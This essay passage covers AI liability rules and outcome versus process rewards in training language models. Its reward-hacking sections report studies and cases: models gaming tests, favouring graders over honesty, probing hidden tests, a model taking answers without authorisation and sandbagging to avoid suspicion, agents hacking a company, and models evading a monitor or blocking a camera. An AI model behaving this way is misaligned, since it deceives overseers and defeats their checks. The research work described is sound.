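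The main danger is that developers can escape liability for harms the standard fails to address. Under ordinary negligence, a developer that learns of a new danger may have to take new precautions even if no regulation mentions them. With full immunity, it can wait until somebody updates the standard. Developers also gain a reason to lobby for a narrow standard and oppose updates, since they keep their immunity without taking precautions the standard omits.

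A safe harbour is less risky when it covers a problem that experts understand well. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could make developers strictly liable when someone steals a model's weights, but let them apply for a safe harbour. Strict liability alone could lead some developers to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen. Security experts know more about preventing theft than anyone knows about making a frontier model reliably safe, so a security standard is less likely than a safety standard to omit something important.

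### Whether records make developers easier to sue

Rules on risk assessment produce documents that claimants can use in court. Suppose an engineer records that a proposed test would cut the chance of a $20 million loss by three percentage points. After an accident, the claimant can take *P* and *L* in Hand's formula from the developer's own files. A developer that expects this may write vaguer assessments, or have its lawyers direct the work to try to keep the results confidential. Vague records are less useful to regulators and the developer's own staff. They can also weaken the developer's defense, because a careful developer may need detailed records to prove that it was careful.

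Immunity would make candid records safer to write, but victims would lose their claims. American aviation law offers a narrower solution. People who sue after a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A law on AI could similarly keep a developer's risk estimates out of court while leaving test results and activity logs available. This would still make some cases harder to win, since a risk estimate may be the best evidence that a developer knew about a danger.

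### Using standards and liability together

Shavell's finding that regulation and liability generally work better together depends on several assumptions. Firms differ in how much harm they could cause, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Firms know their own risks but expect to pay for only part of the harm. The following example shows how the two rules can complement each other, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year:

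| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm, ordinary developer | Expected harm, riskier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Full | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Suppose each developer expects to pay for half the harm it causes, because some victims won't sue. Under liability alone, the ordinary developer takes no precautions, since expected damages of $1.25 million are cheaper than $1.5 million for basic precautions and the remaining damages. The riskier developer takes full precautions, which reduce its own costs from $10 million to $4 million. The total cost to society includes precautions and all expected harm:

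| Rule | Ordinary developer | Riskier developer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Full | 7.5 |
| Basic precautions required, no liability | Basic | Basic | 13 |
| Full precautions required, no liability | Full | Full | 8.5 |
| Basic precautions required, plus liability | Basic | Full | 7 |

Combining a standard with liability works best because the standard makes the ordinary developer take enough care and liability makes the riskier one take more. The best standard is lower than it would be without liability. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar result by assuming instead that firms don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care, which a minimum standard can correct.

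The benefit disappears if meeting the standard gives a developer immunity. In the example, immunity for developers that take basic precautions would raise the total cost from $7 million to $13 million, because the riskier developer would no longer have a reason to take further precautions.

Liability must also be strong enough to change what developers do. If the riskier developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, basic precautions would cost it $2 million including damages, and full precautions $3.2 million, so it would do only the required minimum. The total would again be $13 million. Requiring full precautions from both developers would then be better, at $8.5 million. A standard therefore has to be stricter for catastrophes that developers could never pay for than for accidents that they could afford.

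## Training that rewards final results

When developers train models on mathematics, programming and other tasks with answers that a computer can check, they often reward only the final result. One common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Training repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The training program draws a problem from a large collection.
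2. The model makes several separate attempts at it.
3. A checker, such as a list of correct answers or a set of software tests, scores each final answer, often with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the weights so that attempts that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely.

### One group by hand

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The model makes five attempts:

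| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 + 20 − 6 | 47 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 33 + 20, forgetting the overlap | 53 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 34 + 20 − 7, two mistakes that cancel out | 47 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 4 | 33 + 20, forgetting the overlap | 53 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 33 + 20 − 5, miscounting the overlap | 48 | 0 | −0.82 |

The advantage *A* of an attempt is the distance between its reward *R* and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary:

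*A* = (*R* − average) / standard deviation

Two of the five attempts are right, so the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. A right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, and a wrong one −0.4/0.49 = −0.82. (The version that Liu and colleagues used leaves out the division.)

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that an outcome reward gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore encourages the miscounting in attempt 3 as much as the correct count in attempt 1. This matters less over thousands of problems, because two mistakes rarely cancel out and careful counting succeeds more often. A reliable reward for each step would penalise the miscounting immediately.

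DeepSeek's method also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large effect. If only one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

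### Why developers reward outcomes

Outcome rewards take little time to compute. Suppose a developer has 100,000 problems and the model makes 16 attempts at each. If people needed two minutes to mark each attempt, they would take about 53,000 hours to go through the problems once. A program can compare all 1.6 million answers with a list of correct answers in minutes. GRPO also saves memory because it doesn't use a value model, a second model that older methods train to predict how well an attempt will turn out. But it often needs far more attempts per problem, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

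An outcome reward also leaves the method open. Like a firm under strict liability, the model can benefit from a better method that the rule's author didn't know about. Nobody has to write down how to prove a theorem or find a bug. Outcome rewards therefore suit tasks that, like the work in Ouchi's fashion boutique, have measurable results but methods that are hard to specify.

Training can reinforce a good method only after the model happens to use it. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 8 attempts has about an 8% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to learn to change course after their own failures. When successes were too scarce, training only reinforced the agents' existing habits. Above a threshold, the agents discovered the new behaviour and applied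 it to other rules. The threshold came from thirteen training recipes and did not carry over to new model sizes, so it is not yet a general law.

### Reward hacking

Training that rewards only final results can also reward methods the developer would have forbidden, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests for a programming task.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. With each batch of attempts, the behaviour's weight in the model, on a logarithmic scale, rises by

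Δθ = *c* × π × *Ā*

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is their average advantage and *c* is a constant for the training recipe. After fitting *c* on a single run, the developers compared the formula's predictions with the actual gains in 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79.

Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time, while an exploit always passes. This example omits the division by the standard deviation. When 1% of attempts use the exploit, the average reward is 0.307, the exploit's advantage is 0.693, and π × *Ā* is about 0.007. When half of them use it, the advantage falls to 0.35, but π × *Ā* rises to 0.175, about 25 times as large. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, so a developer who inspects a few attempts early in training may well miss it.

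A model doesn't need to think about its reward to hack it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. The two can occur separately or together:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Does something the designers didn't intend** | A boat in a racing game goes in circles collecting points | A model writes expected test answers into its code because it concludes that this will score higher |
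| **Does what the designers intended** | A model simply solves the task | A model considers the same trick but decides that a grader would probably catch it |

The model in the bottom right cell is the hardest to detect, because its behaviour under supervision is good.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A simple checker cannot judge some results, such as the quality of an essay. Developers then often use a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements but makes mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model is trained heavily on such an imperfect reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled examples, a second reward model learned from those labels, and a language model was then trained to score highly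 on the second model. The gold model's scores showed whether the answers had really improved.

It rose at first and then fell, while the score from the second reward model could keep rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how much the model gains at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

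The curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a distance of about 2.7, then falls to zero at a distance of 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the best distance, so a developer that stops somewhat late loses only part of the benefit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell. The same formula fitted the results, but a simpler quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length, which these methods tend to overvalue, did not stop the decline.

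A developer would also like to know how much more human feedback it needs to move the peak further out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not yield a clear law for its effect.

These curves apply less directly to mathematics and programming. A list of correct answers doesn't have the scattered errors of a learned model. A set of software tests can still have a few large gaps, and a single exploit may be enough to get through one.

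### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training can also change traits that the checker never scores. Suppose attempts 1, 3 and 5 in the worked example each end with a boast about how easy the problem was. Their average advantage is (1.22 + 1.22 − 0.82)/3, or about 0.54, so this group makes boasting more likely. Boasts may accompany mistakes in other groups, so over many groups a trait spreads only if it tends to accompany success.

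*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea in a small simulation. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, not on a separate trait that some actions showed. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among poor ones. It could not spread if no action showed it. In a language model, a general willingness to disregard instructions might spread in the same way if it makes the model more likely to try an exploit that earns reward.

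Anthropic and other researchers reported this kind of spread in 2025. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training models on overt reward hacking increased their misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. A developer that tolerates a harmless-looking trick in its programming tasks may therefore get a model that is less trustworthy elsewhere.

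Changing the instructions can reduce the spread. In inoculation prompting, the developer's instructions during training permit the exploit, so the model can use it without going against the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in other situations. It also doesn't stop the model from learning the exploit. Ozer and Nti instead gave finished models a clearer rule that told them to put the specification first, and this stopped the cheating.

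### Two aims that earn the same reward

A model can also learn the wrong thing from a completely accurate reward. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies on its way to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

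"Get the coin" and "go to the right end" therefore earned the same reward in every training level. The difference appeared only after a distribution shift, when the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them for the wrong aim. The reward in training was exactly what the designers wanted to give, so the agent wasn't gaming it.

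Agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

### Models that side with their grader

Language models may face a similar ambiguity between doing what the developer wants and what the grader rewards, which lead to the same behaviour when the grader works as intended. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

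The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first copy used double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model was following the grader over the users.

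The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what another party wanted, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these the model had been trained to please each time.

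They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The preference for the grader's side, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a further test, the model faced a more serious choice between completing its task and keeping its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

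| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents had their largest effect when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. The late version could therefore behave honestly, but it did so mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

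Reward hacking strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in versions trained to cheat tests.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. A single replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that outcome reward doesn't always produce a reward-seeker. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would normally have.

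Reward-seeking is worrying because of what the model might do when it thinks that no grader is present or that the grader is easy to fool. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, thinks reward-seeking explains the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents hacked the company in pursuit of a high score, though training had presumably never rewarded them for hacking another company. On this account, the agents worked out the hack themselves.

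### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, more variety led the agent towards the right aim. For reward-seeking it might do the reverse, according to a mathematical model in the LessWrong post *Physics of RL*. The model divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on local skill, meaning habits suited to one kind of task. Its expected reward on a task is

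*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, and *S* and *L* are the average rewards for reward-seeking and for local skill. If *S* is larger than *L*, training increases *p*, but local skill also improves with practice and may catch up first.

Training on a wider variety of tasks favours the approach that carries over between them. Suppose practice on one task improves both reward-seeking and local skill by one unit on that task. A tenth of the gain in reward-seeking carries over to every other task, while local skill doesn't carry over. With one task, the two improve equally, but with 101 tasks, reward-seeking improves by 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 units on each task and local skill by only 1. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes for it to overtake local skill.

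The result depends on those assumptions, and the post warns against taking the details too seriously. One commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. Variety might therefore favour honest general skills just as much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups and models, and report that it held up.

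### Stronger checkers, hidden tests and varied tasks

Stronger checkers can reduce gaming. In the earlier example, honest attempts passed 30% of the time and the exploit always passed. If a better checker catches half of the exploits and gives them zero, the exploit still averages 0.5, so training keeps reinforcing it. The checker has to catch more than 70% of exploits before honest attempts score higher on average. If the developer also deducts a point for each exploit caught, that threshold drops to 35%. The threshold also falls as the model gets better at honest solutions, so exploits have the largest advantage on tasks that the model can't yet do. Exploits that the checker misses still get the full reward, and training will favour them.

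Hidden tests also address gaming, because a model can't write code to fit tests it hasn't seen. But a capable agent may look for them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer that checked only for implausibly high scores would have missed this cheating. Hidden tests help against distribution shift only if they cover conditions that the visible tests leave out.

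More varied tasks mainly help with shift. They work when the developer can think of situations, such as a level with the coin in the middle, where the right and wrong aims lead to different results. They do little about a flaw that every checker shares, and Højmark and colleagues doubt that varied tasks can remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well however varied the tasks are, so training does not push the model towards a different aim.

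Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers reward-seeking one of several motives that training could favour for similar reasons. Its *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that inoculation prompting may help well-intentioned models compete, since they can then earn nearly as much reward as other models. A developer could also add tasks that appear to have no grader. But training needs a score for every attempt, so these tasks would still have a grader, and a model that realised this could behave well on them for the same reason as on any other task.

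## Training that rewards each step

An outcome reward needs a result that someone can check, and many important tasks don't produce one in time. If a model predicts a vaccine's effects over thirty years, its developer can't wait to see whether it was right. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research lab Ought argued that developers should judge the model's steps instead. People already judge some projects this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

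Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that process rewards would reduce gaming. Training that uses no outcome measure can't favour tricks that raise one. They called this "safety by construction", though they expected most real systems to combine process and outcome rewards.

To use process rewards, a developer has to split a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. For example, a model asked whether iron supplements would help someone could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A reviewer can check these steps without knowing whether the supplements would help. Process rewards suit tasks whose correct steps are known, as in Ouchi's tin-can factory, much better than tasks like those in his research laboratory.

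### Where step labels come from

People can't score every step of every attempt during training, so developers usually train a process reward model on a labeled sample of steps. The model predicts whether each new step is right.

The labels can come from people, sampling or a proof checker. The earlier problem asked how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the answer is 47. A person who reads "there are 34 multiples of 3" can mark the step as wrong, since there are 33. A program can instead have a model finish the solution many times from that point and count how many endings reach 47. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls this Monte Carlo estimation. This method needs no human labels, but a ten-step solution with 16 continuations per step requires 160 extra attempts.

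Suppose 12 of 16 continuations reach 47 after the correct count, and 3 of 16 do after the wrong one because a later mistake sometimes cancels out the first. The resulting estimates, 0.75 and 0.19, rank the two steps correctly. But some systems count a step as good if any continuation succeeds, so they would accept both. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step isn't correct just because a model can still reach the right answer from it.

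*LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. The method also works for proofs that have no final answer to compare.

A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and multiplying these gives a score for the whole solution. Three steps at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 score 0.91, while three at 0.98, 0.15 and 0.90 score 0.13. A long solution can get a low score without containing a mistake, since twenty steps at 0.98 score 0.67. The developer can use the scores to choose the best of several finished solutions or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't change the model that writes them, so the model can't learn what the scorer overrates.

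### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reported the first broad comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-weight language model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The outcome-based version learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer, while the process-based version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

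| Training | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but with outcome training, more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed steps are rough because reviewers often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a flaw counted only when both reviewers saw it, and 31.7% if one reviewer were enough.

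Outcome labels took only one to four tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. A reward model also learned more about steps from them than Uesato and colleagues expected. Trained only to predict whether the final answer was right, it agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, and with its own outcome labels only 77%. This may be because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks bad behaviour can raise the score, such as when an assistant manipulates users into giving high ratings.

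*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The current reward model scored most of these solutions highly even though their final answers were wrong, so each label was likely to correct a mistake. In a smaller simulation, this selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

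The resulting process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead over the outcome model was 18 percentage points in calculus but only 4 in competition mathematics.

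The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both. Process labels gave better results with every amount of data. Having fewer than 10,000 step labels may explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so they didn't test what would happen if a model trained against the process reward model learned to exploit its mistakes.

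### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek's early results favoured process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that rewarding steps worked better than rewarding only final answers. But in January 2025, the company's technical report on R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Models didn't label steps well enough, and people couldn't label enough of them.
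- A learned process reward model led to reward hacking, and retraining it took more computation and complicated the work.

DeepSeek still considered these models useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had done, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), rewarding only the final answer remained the usual choice for tasks with checkable answers.

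Steps are easier to define for agents, since each search or calculation is a natural unit. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that require several tools. Process reward models ranked a correct attempt first more often than outcome reward models did, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for those from a fine-tuned one. However, the experiment tested ranking rather than training, and the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells data labelling.

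### Working out step rewards from totals

If a developer can work out the value of each step from final results, it doesn't need to buy step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied when this is possible. They compared two ways of recording an attempt with *H* steps:

- Process data: (*s*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *s*_H, *a*_H, *r*_H)
- Outcome data: (*s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_H, *a*_H, *R*), where *R* = *r*₁ + … + *r*_H

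Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *r* the reward for that step. Outcome data contain only the total reward *R*. The method searches for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out each item's price from the totals for many different baskets.

The developer then wants to use these estimated rewards to judge a new policy π, meaning a new way of choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant multiple of

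*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*M*/δ) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of recorded attempts, *M* the number of possible reward functions under consideration and *C* the coverage, which measures how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. Recording four times as many attempts halves this limit on the error. If attempts have twice as many steps, the developer needs eight times as many of them to keep the same limit.

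Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take the same action in the same situation. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten independent steps, the ratio is 2 for each step but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole path. Researchers had thought that learning from totals might depend on the whole-path ratio, which would require 512 times as many attempts as the per-step ratio would. Jia and colleagues proved that the per-step ratio is enough, so outcome data are not fundamentally much worse than process data.

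That advantage largely disappears for a language model that produces one token at a time. Each situation includes all the text so far, so the ratio for the last step is already the ratio for the whole path. The example works only if a situation doesn't include the steps that led to it, as when a robot can reach the same position by several routes. The proof also covers only recorded data, not training in which the model keeps producing new attempts.

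More importantly for gaming, the theorem assumes the recorded rewards are accurate. If a faulty test gives full marks to an exploit, the method will assign high rewards to the steps that led to it. The theorem also defines an outcome as the sum of its step rewards, so it leaves out cases where a person would object to a step even though it led to a good result. These are the cases where Ought expected process rewards to make AI safer.

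### Rewarding progress

Jia and colleagues also examined how to turn estimated chances of success into step rewards. It may seem natural to reward each step by the chance of success after it, but this can favour the wrong solution. Suppose a model can take either of two routes, each with two steps:

| | Chance of success after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60% | 70% | 1.3 |
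| Route B | 20% | 100% | 1.2 |

Route B always succeeds, but adding up the chances gives Route A the higher total. The remedy is to reward each step's change in the chance of success, which researchers call the advantage. If the chance was 30% at the start, Route A earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and Route B earns −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. The intermediate chances cancel out, so each total equals the final chance minus the starting one. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding exact advantages always leads to the same best policy as the original reward, and that rewarding the chances themselves can fail to do so.

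Step rewards calculated from outcomes solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps deserve credit for a result. But because they come from outcomes, they favour an exploit as strongly as the outcome reward does.

### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Fan and colleagues found another way to avoid step labels. They trained a model to check other models' solutions, not to solve problems itself:

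1. The checker reads a problem and a proposed solution, and reasons about them in writing.
2. It labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid.
3. It gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its step labels don't affect the reward.

Training still made the step labels more accurate. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, one small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training. Training probably reinforces careful checking of steps because it leads to more correct verdicts.

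Fan and colleagues derived a lower limit on how much the checker's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid. In bits, it is

*V* − *E* − *S*

*V* is how uncertain the verdict is before the checker starts to write. *E* is an allowance for wrong verdicts, and *S* is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if someone knew which steps were valid. Suppose *V* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.1. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, *E* is 0.47 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If *S* rises to 0.5, the lower limit falls below zero, and the formula no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

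The experiments broadly agree with the formula. In mathematics, the validity of the steps almost determines whether the answer is right. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it missed a necessary one, and the average gains on agent tasks were only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Written reasoning was also essential, since training raised the same model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 points without it.

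One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at verdicts, while its checking of steps improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions without finding the mistake. So outcome training can teach a model to track valid steps, but a developer who looks only at the verdicts may not notice when it stops. The result also doesn't show that a model trained to solve problems will use valid steps in its own solutions.

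### Steps that only look good to the grader

Palandye and colleagues used process rewards to train a model with half a billion weights to solve GSM8K problems. They scored each attempt by the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, by its final answer, or by a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning in a sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
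| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 |

The model rewarded only for its steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Supporters of process rewards would expect the reverse. The paper's abstract describes this model's reasoning as more valid, but the detailed results contradict that. Its solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions and sometimes repeated steps.

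The form of the reward may explain this. Suppose a solution has four steps, two of them right, and scores 0.5. If the program accepts repeats, writing both correct steps again raises the score to 4/6, or 0.67. The repeated steps earn credit without improving the solution, like the paperwork in the earlier checklist example. The researchers penalised attempts with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference, but six steps would not exceed that limit for a four-step problem. A small weight on the final answer was enough to make the reasoning much better. The sample and the model are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

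### Wrong labels on unfamiliar problems

A process reward model can also go wrong without any gaming, because the steps it judges differ from those it learned from. Fan and colleagues compared how well several models found mistakes in increasingly difficult mathematics:

| Source of training labels | School problems (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
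| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Final verdicts only | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

The first two rows use the same underlying model, so the gap between them probably comes mainly from the labels. The model in the last row is newer and writes out its reasoning, which may account for much of its lead. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) likewise states that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

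Process rewards don't necessarily make the trained model itself perform better under a distribution shift either. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on algebra problems from another collection. Every model got 60% to 70% of them wrong, with no clear difference between process and outcome training. Lightman and colleagues' exam results are more encouraging, but the exam problems were fairly similar to the training problems.

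In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) say it is an open question whether a model that learned to find mistakes in mathematics can also find them in fields such as medicine and law, where the reasoning is less orderly and mistakes are less clear-cut. They collected solutions with expert notes on the errors, partly to help answer this question.

### Rewarding foresight

Even scoring every step well doesn't prevent all gaming, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores together. A model can then learn to take one step that makes later steps easier to game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

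Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. An overseer gives the tests 1 point if they are correct, but doesn't check whether they are thorough. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, which is 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it rewards trivial tests with a total of 2.0 and thorough tests with only 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on that step's score, which is 1 either way, so the reward doesn't encourage trivial tests.

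In symbols, ordinary training chooses the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards

while MONA chooses the one that maximises

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same information about each step.

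| Task | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests | Lower measured score, but better programs on separate, thorough tests |
| Summarise a loan application without a personal detail, then decide from the summary | Hide the detail in the tone of the summary | Decisions didn't depend on the detail |
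| Push one box into a hole in a simple grid world, watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of the forbidden detail, but ordinary training taught the model to evade it. This is one reason to be wary of rewards computed from a model's private reasoning. The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps per attempt, and the third used a toy problem, so all three were much simpler than the work of an agent that runs for days. In the grid world, MONA worked despite some errors in the overseer's predictions. Training over more steps at once made up for worse predictions, but training over too many brought the cheating back.

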